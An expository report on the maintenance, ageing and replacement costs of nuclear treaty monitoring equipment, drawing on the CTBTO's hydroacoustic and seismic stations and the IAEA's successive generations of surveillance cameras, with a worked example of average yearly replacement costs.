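# Lifecycle Costs of Treaty Verification Equipment: Maintenance, Ageing and Replacement of Monitoring Networks

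## Why monitoring equipment keeps costing money after it is installed

Verification means checking, through data or inspection, that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. In nuclear treaties, much of this work depends on equipment such as seismometers, cameras, seals and radiation detectors. Buying and installing a device is only the first part of its lifecycle cost, which also includes operation, repair, replacement and disposal. The later costs recur for as long as the monitoring continues. Hardware for monitoring AI chips and data centres would incur the same kinds of costs, and most of the evidence about them comes from two nuclear regimes.

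The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty outlaws all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, the CTBTO, already builds and runs its monitoring network. When complete, this International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Seismic stations record shaking in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect noble gases that leak from an explosion. Many of the sites are remote, so getting a technician there can take more work than the repair itself.

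The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors count and measure the material, but they cannot be present all year. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes the equipment that monitors the material between visits. Two or more cameras typically overlook a storage area such as a spent fuel pond. Seals show whether someone has opened a container. Unattended monitoring systems continuously record radiation, temperature or flow, using a computer and backup power supply in a tamper-indicating cabinet. The IMS has a few hundred large fixed sites, whereas the IAEA has many small pieces of equipment inside plants run by others. It had about 55,600 active items at its headquarters and in 59 states in mid-2025, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency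 of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### From design to disposal

Much of the later cost depends on how the equipment is designed and tested. The CTBTO, for example, is developing a modular hydroacoustic station so that crews could repair underwater parts in place. The design still needs testing, but the organization expects it could save money. The IAEA has to authorize a type of equipment before inspectors may use it routinely, and it evaluates reliability and transportability as well as measurement. It then runs each unattended system at its Vienna headquarters, where faults are cheap to fix, for at least 90 days, which was about the interval between inspectors' visits when the IAEA described the practice.

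Installing a station requires more than the instrument itself. The CTBTO's *Major Purchase Categories*, a standing list of what the organization buys, includes site surveys, civil works, low-voltage power networks for remote places and lightning protection. A station counts as installed once it can start its testing phase, and as certified only when it meets all the technical specifications and performance criteria. By the end of 2025, 293 stations had reached certification.

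Once stations are operating, they regularly need minor work. During 2025 more than 130 IMS stations needed maintenance or technical support, on site or remotely, and the CTBTO's logistics staff processed 381 shipments. Technicians repaired sensors, power supplies and roofs, restocked spares, fixed software and recalibrated detectors. Slow customs clearance can delay a part that is otherwise ready to fit.

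Stations and their components eventually reach the end of their service life or become obsolete, and must be replaced or largely renovated rather than repaired. The CTBTO calls this recapitalization, and it worked on or finished 62 such projects in 2025. Each project requires revalidation, a fresh review of the station's certified status, because new equipment can change what the station detects. Replacement also interrupts the flow of data. The communication links to IMS sites were available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, and the CTBTO attributed most of the shortfall to long power cuts and site work, including some recapitalization.

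A device requires labour even at the end of its life. Equipment from a nuclear facility may be contaminated, so an IAEA laboratory checks returned components and seals for radiation before anyone reuses or discards them.

### Four reasons to replace a device

Parts of monitoring equipment wear out, and the IAEA's *Management of Ageing and Obsolescence of Instrumentation and Control Systems and Equipment* (2022) describes how this happens in nuclear power plants, whose instruments have many components similar to those in treaty equipment. Heat speeds the loss of fluid from electrolytic capacitors, charge-storing parts common on circuit boards, until they dry out and fail. Repeated warming and cooling makes a board and its components expand at different rates, which fatigues the solder. Radiation darkens optical fibres. Inspection also wears connector pins slightly each time a technician removes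 a unit. Some equipment stays sound for decades, while other equipment degrades badly within a few years. Weather and theft also cause problems at IMS stations. Station operators who answered the survey in *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy* ranked flooding and temperature swings as their top environmental problems, and theft was the most common form of vandalism.

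A working device may still be impossible to keep in service because nobody makes its parts or updates its software any more. In *Nuclear power plants* (2007), the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, distinguishes this "technology ageing", usually called obsolescence, from physical wear. Once the last spare circuit board has been used, the next board failure puts the instrument out of service permanently, even if its other parts still work. For the IMS, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, list a shortage of spare parts, a future lack of specialized suppliers and the loss of engineers' knowledge among the main risks. The replacement is rarely identical to the old equipment, so its cost includes the work of adapting to it. The IAEA describes how plant operators have to fit new technology to the older systems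 around it, find evidence that the new software is sound and retrain their staff.

Monitoring equipment can need new security measures while its hardware still works. Monitoring data are useful in a dispute only if other governments believe that nobody altered them, and safeguards instruments often send their data over lines that the IAEA does not control. The instruments therefore authenticate what they send, typically with a cryptographic signature that outsiders can check but not forge. If someone learns to forge the signature, an accused government can claim that a working camera's pictures are fake. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar name quantum computing as a development that might undo the protection of IMS data in this way. Unlike wear, which affects devices one at a time, a broken signature scheme affects every device that uses it at once. A software update may be enough if the old processor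 can run the new scheme.

Finally, the thing being monitored can change. The IAEA is preparing safeguards for molten salt reactors, floating reactors and underground repositories for spent fuel, and it has had instruments built specially for a Japanese plant that will make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Cameras designed for a storage pond are of little use in a sealed tunnel. The IMS mostly avoids this problem because underground explosions still produce much the same seismic signals as they always have. Equipment for monitoring AI hardware would be affected, because data centre owners replace their chips every few years.

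### The average yearly cost

The basic sum for replacement is short. For a station with *n* components, where *p* is the price of replacing a component and *L* is its service life in years, the average yearly cost *C* is

*C* = *p*₁/*L*₁ + *p*₂/*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ/*L*ₙ

The figures below are invented, and describe no real station.

| Component | Price | Service life | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
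| Computers | $40,000 | 5 years | $8,000 |
| Digitizers (which turn the sensor's signal into data) | $200,000 | 10 years | $20,000 |
| Sensors | $300,000 | 15 years | $20,000 |
| Power and housing | $450,000 | 30 years | $15,000 |
| **Whole station** | **$990,000** | | **$63,000** |

The computers are the cheapest item to buy, at 4% of the total price, but they account for 13% of the yearly cost because they last only five years.

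The lifespan, *L*, is the hardest term to estimate. It ends when the device wears out, loses support, stops being secure or has to observe something different, whichever happens first. If the maker of the digitizers stops supporting them after seven years, the station's average yearly cost rises from $63,000 to about $71,600, even if they still work as well as ever. For the IMS, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar describe lifespan estimates based on manufacturers' stated lifespans, forecasts of obsolescence, some 20 years of failure records and station operators' experience. The estimates also take into account the cost of maintaining a subsystem compared with replacing it, and are then used to calculate average costs for each subsystem.

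*C* covers only replacement, not staff, electricity or routine maintenance. *p* must include freight, installation and revalidation as well as the catalogue price. The example also assumes constant prices for 30 years, but real suppliers will change their prices over that time.

### Bunched bills

Nobody ever receives a bill for $63,000. In 24 of the first 30 years the invented station needs no replacements at all. The money falls due like this:

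| Year | What needs replacing | Bill | Left in a fund that receives $63,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Computers | $40,000 | $275,000 |
| 10 | Computers, digitizers | $240,000 | $350,000 |
| 15 | Computers, sensors | $340,000 | $325,000 |
| 20 | Computers, digitizers | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| 25 | Computers | $40,000 | $675,000 |
| 30 | Everything | $990,000 | $0 |

All four cycles coincide in year 30, when the bill is almost 16 times the annual average. A network of 30 such stations, all opened in the same year, would cost an average of $1.89 million a year but $29.7 million in year 30. An agency that estimated upkeep from its first nine years would put it too low, because those years include only one modest round of new computers.

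One remedy is a reserve fund. If the owner of the single station pays in $63,000 every year, the fund covers each bill and reaches zero just after the largest, as the last column of the table shows. This works only if the agency can carry money from one budget period to the next and its member states leave the balance alone. After the payment in year 25, the fund holds $675,000 with nothing due for five years, and a finance ministry could mistake this balance for a surplus.

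The other remedy is to stagger the work. If the 30 stations had opened one a year, then once the oldest reached 30 the network would cost $1.89 million every year, because each year one station would be turning 5, one 10, and so on up to 30. A network built all at once can reach that pattern only by replacing some equipment earlier or later than planned. For example, it could replace the digitizers at three stations a year from year 6 to year 15, so that the first are replaced four years early and the last five years late. From then on, digitizers would cost a steady $600,000 a year. Staggering also means that the network always contains several generations of equipment, each with its own spares and software. The CTBTO is trying to reduce the number of versions of its station software in use, but it installs the latest release only on newly deployed computers, so its progress depends on how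 quickly it replaces them.

Staggering replacements reduces a technical risk as well as the financial one. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list the simultaneous failure of stations of similar age or in similar surroundings as one of the dangers to the IMS.

### Planned replacement or running to failure

Engineers usually explain why working equipment should be replaced with the "bathtub curve", a graph of failure rate against time. The rate starts high because of manufacturing defects, falls to a long flat stretch, and climbs again as parts wear out. The IAEA's report on plant instruments uses a simplified version to compare three strategies: keeping old equipment going, for instance by improving the conditions around it; replacing everything; and a mixture of both. It adds that replacement can bring back the early failures, which engineers call infant mortality. Replacing a part while its failure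 rate is flat therefore doesn't improve reliability and may reduce it. For wear, planned replacement makes sense only once the failure rate has started to rise, and then only if an unexpected failure costs more than a planned replacement.

Running equipment to failure often looks good on money alone. Suppose the invented digitizers from the earlier example would last 14 years on average if left alone, instead of the planned 10. Planned replacement costs $20,000 a year, and running to failure costs less unless each breakdown adds more than $80,000 in emergency freight, travel and rushed orders.

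This sum leaves out the lost data. In a planned replacement, the new unit is on site before the old one comes out. After a breakdown, the station delivers no data during the ordering, manufacture, customs clearance and travel. For this reason, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar advise against running IMS equipment until it fails, citing a high risk of prolonged periods without data. Undersea repairs can be slow. The CTBTO spent 2025 preparing to mend the trunk cable of a hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. It tested the shore end, ordered a new section of cable and inspected a candidate ship, and it planned the repair itself for 2026.

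In practice the CTBTO gives priority to components that fail often or whose failure would cause long downtime, and it runs robust ones past their planned replacement dates to save money. That seems sensible as long as the failure records are good enough to tell the two groups apart. The organization still made 18 urgent purchases in 2025 for stations that had dropped below a usable standard or were about to.

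Duplicate equipment partly resolves the dilemma, since a part can fail without loss of data if a second one is already running. The IAEA credits redundancy, modular design and preventive maintenance for availability above 99.9% in its cameras, electronic seals and other field systems in the year to June 2025, a figure it calculates from the number of failures per use. But every duplicate adds to the yearly cost. A second set of digitizers at the invented station, with the same ten-year life, would raise its average yearly cost from $63,000 to $83,000.

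## The test-ban network from construction to first repairs, 1996 to 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By April 1997, governments' technical experts were working out how reliable its monitoring stations would have to be. They met as Working Group B, a committee of the CTBTO's member states. The CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) contains their proposals. Much of the network's current running cost follows from those proposals and from other choices governments made while building it.

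### What a station has to deliver

The main measure is data availability, the share of the data a station should deliver that arrives in usable form. For primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and for infrasound and hydroacoustic stations, the experts set a minimum of 98% over a year, with 97% arriving on time. A station can therefore miss about seven days of data a year, so a single part held in customs for two weeks can put it below the standard. Radionuclide stations need 95%, and may not be down for more than seven days in a row or 15 days in a year. Auxiliary seismic stations send data only when the data centre in Vienna requests them. Those that already existed could gain certification with 90%, although the experts wanted them to come as close as possible to the primary stations.

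The experts intended these figures for a set of operational manuals. The manuals are still drafts because only a conference of the treaty's parties can approve them, and it cannot meet until the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO's *Operational Manual for Seismological Monitoring and the International Exchange of Seismological Data* (2004) was already in its tenth revision. The targets have hardly changed, and the CTBTO (2015) gave the same range of 95% to 98%, depending on the type of station.

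Working Group B knew that a high standard would be expensive to maintain, and tried to reduce some of the expense through design. It asked for stations that use little power and run unattended, with solar panels where possible and protection against lightning. A buffer would hold at least seven days of seismic, infrasound or hydroacoustic data, so that a broken link would delay the data but not lose them. Radionuclide stations in places with less than weekly transport would keep their own spares. Even so, the experts expected the finished network to cost about $30 million a year to operate and maintain, compared with more than $100 million to equip and install. At that rate, total spending on operation and maintenance would exceed the initial cost in about four years.

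### Certification and contracts

Certification went unevenly. *The CTBT Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years*, by Lawrence, Haralabus and colleagues, reports that ten of the 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified between December 2000 and June 2007. The last one took another ten years. By then, about 90% of all IMS facilities were in operation (CTBTO, 2017). Progress since has been slow because the easy sites are finished. Only two more stations gained certification between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. Of the 28 still uncertified, eight have their equipment, two are under construction, five are at the contract stage and 13 have not been started.

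A network that grows this way has a lot of equipment of about the same age. *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, the survey mentioned earlier, reports that most systems had been running for more than 16 years and most stations had been revalidated at most once. The CTBTO has kept major equipment running beyond its planned life and put off replacing it, so in 2023 it began work on a 20-year replacement plan.

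Certification also changes who does the work. In 2003, Galindo Arranz described the usual sequence in *A Global Network of Hydroacoustic Stations for Monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A single contractor, chosen by international tender, designs, builds, installs and tests a station. Once the station is certified, the CTBTO makes an operation and maintenance agreement with a station operator, typically a local institution with other duties.

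The CTBTO calls these agreements post-certification activity contracts. In 2025 they covered 170 stations and noble gas systems, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). They are used for every type of station except auxiliary seismic ones. The operator runs the station and deals with problems on site, while the CTBTO provides training, support contracts for equipment and help with larger repairs. For some complicated radionuclide systems, the manufacturer makes the preventive maintenance visits. The CTBTO uses a standard operation and maintenance plan to hold down running costs without leaving operators short of money, and 141 stations had adopted it by 2025.

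To get spare parts through customs, the CTBTO needs a facility agreement with the host government, not just a contract with the operator. The agreement exempts its equipment from taxes and duties. Of the 89 host countries, 50 have signed one, but only 42 of the agreements are in force, nearly 30 years after construction began. In 2025 the CTBTO delivered 350 shipments to 63 of the host countries.

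### How much data has arrived

The table compares the minimum standards with results from 2014 and 2024. The 2014 figures come from *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015), and the 2024 figures come from the CTBTO.

| Network | Minimum | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.70% | 87.82% |
| Infrasound | 98% | 97.68% | 97.54% |
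| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 88.78% | 84.52% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 90% for existing stations | 86.07% | 84.14% |
| Radionuclide particles | 95% | 83.01% | 95.53% |
| Radionuclide noble gas | 95% (a goal) | 75.06% | 87.32% |

Only one of the 12 results, that of the particle stations in 2024, reaches its minimum. A station can transmit all year and still score badly, because the CTBTO does not count all the data it receives. Since 2013 it has excluded seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data if the sensor supplied no input or the signal never varied. It counts radionuclide data only after analysts have reviewed and categorized them.

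The two radionuclide networks improved by about 12 percentage points over the decade, while primary seismic stations declined by almost eight. The primary network's shortfall in 2024 was equivalent to between four and five of its 45 certified stations sending no data all year. Ageing may be part of the reason. Replacement projects were under way or finished at 12 of the 45 stations in 2025, and such projects themselves interrupt data. But two years of figures aren't enough to tell whether ageing contributed, and infrasound stations of similar age stayed very close to their target.

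In 1997 the experts predicted that availability would depend heavily on power failures, lightning and communications. Power is still a problem. Excluding sites that had long power cuts or engineering work, the CTBTO's communication links were available 99.6% of the time in 2025, which would have met their target. Most of the trouble was therefore at the stations, not in the network connecting them. Lightning has been a serious enough problem that *IMS Guidelines*, by Martysevich, Diendorfer and Sid Ahmed, sets out a minimum standard for grounding and protection.

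A less obvious cause of data loss is the GPS receivers that stations use to time their data. These count weeks up to a fixed limit and restart from zero roughly every 20 years, and a receiver that handles the reset badly puts the wrong date on its data. Haralabus, Stanley and Zampolli, in *The sustainment of the IMS Hydrophone Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT*, list this among the ways hydrophone stations could lose data, alongside faulty interface software and satellite links. They describe an upgrade that would save all data in a local store that staff can reach remotely. The 20-year cycle is longer than the life of most computers but shorter than the life of the network, so staff have to keep track of it.

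Rich countries also run short of parts. Most of the CTBTO's 18 urgent purchases in 2025 were for radionuclide stations, including some in Australia, Canada and Japan. More can fail in these stations than in a seismometer in a vault, because they pull at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter and then measure the filter with a sensitive detector. Stations also suffer vandalism. Operators reported theft most often, followed by damage to infrastructure.

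### Auxiliary stations, where the host pays

The treaty makes each host country responsible for the regular operation, maintenance and physical security of its auxiliary seismic stations. It provides for 120 of these stations, and 110 had been certified by the end of 2025. The CTBTO's regular budget covers only the transmission and authentication of their data, which typically means an interface computer and a backup power supply. The CTBTO could therefore, in principle, maintain a secure link to a station whose seismometer has failed and whose host cannot afford to replace it.

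Governments disagreed about the auxiliary network from the start. In 1997 Working Group B could not reach consensus on whether to spend anything on it that year, although the experts considered its data essential for locating seismic events as precisely as the treaty's verification requires.

Host funding has worked about as well as central funding, judging by average data delivery. The host-funded auxiliary stations delivered 84.14% of their data in 2024, less than four percentage points below the centrally funded primary stations and only two points below their own 2014 figure. But many auxiliary stations belong to larger seismic networks with their own maintenance programmes, and their results can mask poor performance at the rest. If one of the 110 stations sent no data all year, the average would fall by less than a point. The CTBTO acknowledges that upkeep has been a significant challenge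 for developing countries whose stations do not belong to such a network.

Outside help for a station can continue for decades, as it has for Indonesia's AS40, at Cibinong. In 1997 it was the only auxiliary station on Working Group B's list of possible equipment projects, at an estimated $50,000, and France planned to finish installing the equipment that year. By 2025 AS40 and another Indonesian station, AS41, were again out of action or close to it, and the CTBTO made urgent purchases for both. Both stations resumed operation that year, and work on the remaining Indonesian stations was planned for 2026. Indonesia's facility agreement also came into force in 2025, which should make it easier to import future parts.

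AS57 at Borovoye, Kazakhstan, also resumed operation in 2025, while a replacement project there was still in progress. Kazakhstan, the European Union, Germany and Italy are among the donors that support auxiliary stations in developing countries and countries in transition. The CTBTO worked to stabilize stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka during the year, and bought new equipment for Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines.

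Donations can restore a station, but it is less clear that they can keep it running, because donors usually pay for projects, while electricity, guards and technicians cost money every month. Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations* that joint upgrades also build local skills and give operators a stronger sense of ownership. If so, these benefits may matter more than the equipment. In 2025 the CTBTO was still asking operators for up-to-date inventories of their stations' equipment, without which it would have trouble planning replacements.

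### Hydrophone stations built to be left alone

The most expensive upkeep problem in the IMS is underwater and began with a choice made during the treaty negotiations. As Lawrence and colleagues recount, governments considered free-standing buoys that would periodically report summaries of the sounds they detected, but chose hydrophones (underwater microphones) connected to the shore by cable. Cables would cost more at first but less to run, and would deliver better data.

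The first plan had 20 cabled stations, which governments found too expensive. They cut it to 11, and then to six hydrophone stations and five "T-phase" stations. T-phase stations are seismometers on steep islands that pick up underwater sound after it passes into the rock. They are cheap and easy to reach, but noisy, and the CTBTO cannot use the arrival times they record to locate an event. The compromise saved money on construction but left the network with little redundancy, so losing any one hydrophone station matters a great deal.

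Most of these stations have two cables, running out from opposite sides of an island so that the land does not block the sound. At the end of each cable are three hydrophones in a triangle, about two kilometres apart. Floats hold them above the seabed at the depth where sound travels furthest. The original specification called for one working hydrophone and two backups on each cable. The engineers later spread the three apart and used all of them, so that differences in arrival time would show the direction of a sound. This improved the instrument but left no spares. One of the three hydrophones in the southern triplet at Ascension Island has since failed.

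Nobody can service this equipment without a ship, so the designers tried to make servicing unnecessary. In 1997 Working Group B provisionally specified an average of 20 years between failures for the underwater parts. This became a standard requirement of at least 20 years without maintenance. Crews lay the whole triplet as one continuous string, which is quick and reliable, but they can't easily remove a single failed component afterwards. The stations are expensive even without repairs. HA11, at Wake Island in the Pacific, cost $18 million, more than any station the CTBTO had built before.

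### The loss and rebuilding of HA3 and HA4

The hydrophone station HA3, which dates from January 2003, is on Robinson Crusoe Island in Chile's Juan Fernández archipelago, about 670 km from the mainland. On 27 February 2010 it recorded a magnitude 8.8 earthquake. The resulting tsunami devastated the island's main settlement and destroyed the station, cutting off its data. HA3's sensors were about 25 km out at sea, but the ground station that served them was on the shore (CTBTO, 2010).

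Rebuilding took four years and cost more than $20 million, according to the CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. The first data from the new hydrophones reached Vienna on 2 March 2014. The original station had operated for seven of its intended 20 years. The new station's cable and the buoy marking its route need upkeep, because the cable comes ashore in a bay used by fishing boats, cruise ships and cargo ships. Haralabus and colleagues describe the buoy, which has a flashing light, and recommend that divers routinely inspect the cable's protective casing down to about 30 metres.

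HA4, in the French Crozet Islands of the southern Indian Ocean, took even longer. *Installation of new stations in the hydroacoustic monitoring network* records that contractors first installed it in early 2000, but that version was never certified. It was damaged during a repair and then by a series of anchoring incidents. *Installing a Hydroacoustic Station at the Crozet Islands* (2012) sets out the plan to remove the old equipment and install a new shore facility, cables and hydrophones.

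Much of the difficulty in re-establishing station HA04 was reaching the Crozet Islands. They are accessible only by ship, the nearest port is almost 3,000 km away, and work at sea is possible only during a short southern summer, according to the CTBTO's *Installation of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04 Crozet* (2017). *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France* (Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) describes an operation involving three ships. A French supply ship mapped the seabed in February 2016 and brought the shore team in December, landing them by helicopter. A cable ship collected the underwater system on the east coast of the United States and sailed to the islands via Cape Town.

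The ship began work on 20 December and met storms several times a week, with sustained winds of 100 km/h soon after it had landed the first cable. The crew still had both triplets in place by the end of the month. HA4 was certified in June 2017, more than 17 years after the first installation. The treaty's network had no certified hydrophones at Crozet during that time. A larger stock of spares would not have shortened the wait much, because the project needed a complete new station, a suitable ship and good enough weather in the same few weeks.

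### The broken cable at HA8

In March 2014, the month HA3 resumed sending data, the northern triplet of HA8 stopped. HA8, at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, has been there since 2000 and is the oldest hydroacoustic station in the IMS. Its southern triplet kept working. Engineers tested the northern cable by sending light along the optical fibre and timing the reflections, which placed the fault 189 km from shore. The cable is about 215 km long and lies more than 1.5 km deep at that point.

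The northern triplet sent no data for 12 years. The CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes how a cable ship reached it in 2026, after loading in Singapore and calling at Sri Lanka. The crew could not see the cable, so they lowered a grapnel that cuts a cable and keeps hold of one end. They first brought up the end leading to the hydrophones and connected it to test equipment on board. This gave the first confirmation that the triplet still worked. The crew put that end back on the seabed, recovered the end leading to shore and spliced on a length of new, better-armoured cable. They laid the new cable back towards the hydrophones and made a second splice there. Data reached the shore station on 17 June 2026, and all 11 hydroacoustic stations were fully operational for the first time.

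The CTBTO regards this repair as evidence for repairing old stations instead of replacing them. The evidence is persuasive for the hardware, since hydrophones with a 20-year design life worked again 26 years after installation, despite having no power for the last 12, and the CTBTO avoided the cost of a full rebuild. The repair is a weaker example of how to sustain a monitoring network. It took little more than a month, including travel and testing, but the CTBTO went without the northern data for over 12 years, under a standard that allows about seven days of missing data a year. The project also depended on resources from the United States and the United Kingdom, with further help from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia.

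### Why the CTBTO waits for underwater parts to fail

The CTBTO's specialists generally advise against running equipment until it fails, but they do this with underwater equipment. Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz explain the policy in *Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment* by dividing a station into parts with very different lifespans.

| Part | Expected life | Main risks | Upkeep |
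|---|---|---|---|
| Shore electronics | About 5 years | Ageing, power surges | Planned replacement, spares rotated every 2 years |
| Cable near the shore | Well over 40 years | Anchors, fishing, surf, corrosion of the casing | Inspection by divers every 1 to 5 years, repair after failure |
| Cable in deep water | Well over 40 years | Fishing, landslides, strong currents | Repair after failure |
| Hydrophone triplet | More than 25 to 30 years | As for the deep cable, plus long-term strain from currents | Replacement of the triplet alone after failure |

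The reasoning is sound for the cables, because an anchor or a landslide is just as likely to damage a new cable as an old one, so early replacement would cost a great deal and prevent very little damage. The casing near the shore does wear, and engineers inspect it. At HA1, off south-western Australia, inspections in 2018 and 2019 found that surf, moving sand and corrosion were destroying the cast-iron pipe around the cable. Haralabus and colleagues give two options for the damaged stretch, which are to lay a new cable in new pipe or to run a new cable through a hole drilled beneath the surf zone.

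The triplets are at higher risk from ageing than the cables. By May 2026 the oldest hydrophone station was 26 years old and the median age was 20, according to the CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026). Several triplets have therefore reached or passed their design life and are nearing the end of the longer life their manufacturers estimated. If triplets begin to fail from wear, they could do so at several stations within a few years.

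A replacement budget based only on service lives would also leave out sudden damage, which has hurt this network most. Three of the six hydrophone stations suffered a major loss in about 26 years, roughly one every nine years. At the price of rebuilding HA3, covering such losses would require setting aside over $2 million a year, on top of any money for wear. This figure gives only the rough size of the risk, because three events are far too few for a reliable rate and HA8 needed only a cable repair. An agency that pays for each disaster when it happens still bears this cost, but it also has to find the money while the station is out of service.

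### A station that crews could repair at sea

The modular design mentioned in the previous section is meant to make the underwater parts replaceable one at a time. Crews would still lay the triplet as a single string, since that method has worked well. But the main components would sit on a common frame and join through connectors that can be plugged and unplugged underwater. If a hydrophone failed, a remotely operated vehicle could replace it without disturbing the rest of the triplet. By 2025, engineers had successfully tested a first prototype of the latch that holds these connections.

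Modularity would have been of limited use in the three cases above. The tsunami at HA3 destroyed the shore station, HA4 needed replacing from the shore outwards, and the break at HA8 was in the middle of a long cable. Modularity would help most with a fault like the failed hydrophone at Ascension Island, where the alternatives are to accept the loss or replace a whole triplet. Even then, someone would have to hire a ship to take the vehicle out. The connectors would also add parts that can leak or fail, so the engineers have to show that making repairs easier doesn't make them more frequent.

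The CTBTO planned to discuss a prototype for the next generation of hydrophone stations with suppliers in Vienna in September 2026. It also wanted their help with calibrating stations in place and with using a cable's optical fibre as a sensor, which could give warning of damage before the data stop. Any repair method will have to work at depths of up to about 2,500 metres for most of the network's cables, and up to 5,200 metres for the one at Wake Island.

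## Replacing the IAEA's surveillance cameras, from film to the current generation

The IAEA has used four main generations of surveillance cameras since about 1972. It replaced each earlier generation mainly because it could no longer get the equipment or parts for it, even where the cameras still worked well. The IAEA depends on a commercial market whose products change every few years. By contrast, the CTBTO's oldest hydrophones have outlived their design life and still do the same job.

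| Generation | In use | Number | Published cost | Reason for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | About 1972 to at least 1997 | In about 290 facilities in 1990 | About $2,300 a unit | Film and cameras went out of production |
| Analogue video, including the MIVS | From 1976 (MIVS from 1990) | 50 in the first MIVS production order | About $13,000 per MIVS unit | Spares and makers' support ran short |
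| Digital systems built on the DCM-14 module | 1998 to about 2019 (planned) | Over 200 units by about 2001 | About $2.5 million a year in 1999–2001 | Critical components became obsolete |
| Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) | From 2012 | To replace over 1,200 older cameras | No unit price | Successor planned for after 2028 |

### Film cameras and the home-movie market

The IAEA's first standard camera was a Minolta Super-8 home-movie camera in a tamper-indicating box, with a timer that exposed single frames at set intervals. The IAEA reported in 1977 that the earliest versions had been in use for over five years. A film held 7,200 frames, enough for 25 days at one frame every five minutes. The frames had no dates. Inspectors had to take the film away for developing, so they could not ask the plant operator about a picture while still on site.

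The camera still became dependable. *Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards* puts its reliability in 1986 at 95.7%, human errors included. But the IAEA was buying from a market that served amateurs, and *Future trends in compact TV surveillance systems* described in 1985 how their needs controlled the supply. Amateurs were switching to video, and by 1990 almost nobody still made 8-mm cameras or film.

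The IAEA chose an American design, the Modular Integrated Video System (MIVS), as one of its main replacements for the film camera. Gartner and Dawes (1990) compared the two in *The modular integrated video system (MIVS)*. The video unit cost more than five times as much, and tape for 90 days cost $20, compared with $10 for undeveloped film. But MIVS could run longer between visits at short intervals. A tape held 26,000 scenes, enough for 90 days at five-minute intervals, while a film camera could last that long only by taking a picture every 18 minutes. Where a facility needed the shorter interval, saving a few inspector trips could have covered the price difference.

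Video brought a new maintenance cost, however. The tape recorders were the most heavily used part, so each unit had two, which recorded alternate pictures. Engineers recorded over three million scenes in a five-month reliability test and another ten million while studying how the recorders wore. Based on these tests, the IAEA decided to replace every recorder in the field after two years. Inspectors could do this during a normal visit because the recorders, display and power supply were modules that snapped in and out. With the film camera, they had to swap the whole unit.

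The IAEA requested the MIVS in October 1985, and the first production unit reached a facility four years and four months later, in February 1990. The IAEA planned to finish replacing film by 1994 but missed that date. *Testing New Surveillance Equipment for Safeguards Applications*, by Fortakov, Gaertner and colleagues, lists twin film cameras among the equipment still in use in 1997. Some facilities may have gone straight from film to digital.

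### The DCM-14 and the missing radiation test

Analogue video had a shorter life than film. By the mid-1990s, some single-camera systems accounted for a significant share of all surveillance failures, according to Fortakov and colleagues. Spare parts and manufacturers' support were also getting hard to find. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commercial move to cheap digital components essentially forced the IAEA to go digital too.

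According to Whichello and Gartner, the IAEA had started on that step in December 1993, when it joined a European project to develop a digital camera called Gemini. It adopted a policy for the whole transition in October 1995 and then tested three candidates, from the United States, France and Germany. Each had to run for at least 150 unit-months in real facilities (15 cameras for ten months, for example) so that engineers could estimate the average time between failures. Each also went through environmental tests, a trial of how easily inspectors could use it, and a vulnerability test, in which specialists assess how well a device resists tampering and forged data.

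The IAEA selected the German design. Its central part was the DCM-14, a module that turned the signal from an analogue camera into digital images. The IAEA used the module in a family of systems, from a battery-powered camera that could run for 100 days to a console for 16 cameras. The agency approved the family in July 1998, about four and a half years after joining the Gemini project.

*Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports a single failure in 170 unit-months of field testing. Taken at face value, that is one failure per camera every 14 years, but the sample was small. If failures occur at a constant rate, the result is also compatible, at 90% confidence, with an average of only 44 months between failures. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

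Some cameras in service began to change the dates on their images and lose their settings. The designer suspected a timing circuit and issued new firmware in December 1999, but the same faults returned in upgraded units the following spring. In August 2000 the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organization, bombarded a camera with neutrons and reproduced every symptom. Radiation was corrupting the memory and processors. The developer had not designed for radiation because the IAEA's specification had not mentioned it. Also in 2000, the IAEA had installed cameras in places with high neutron doses.

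The US support programme spent over $500,000 on finding and correcting the fault, in addition to the cost of independent testing. This was about a fifth of what the IAEA was spending each year on the new equipment. Pepper and colleagues put the independent testing at less than 10% of the overall expense and argue that it was worth the money. That seems right, since a radiation test before approval could have exposed the problem cheaply. The IAEA's own spending in 1999–2001 averaged up to $37,500 per installed unit. The true average may be lower, because the spending may include equipment still in storage.

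### Nine years to develop the next camera

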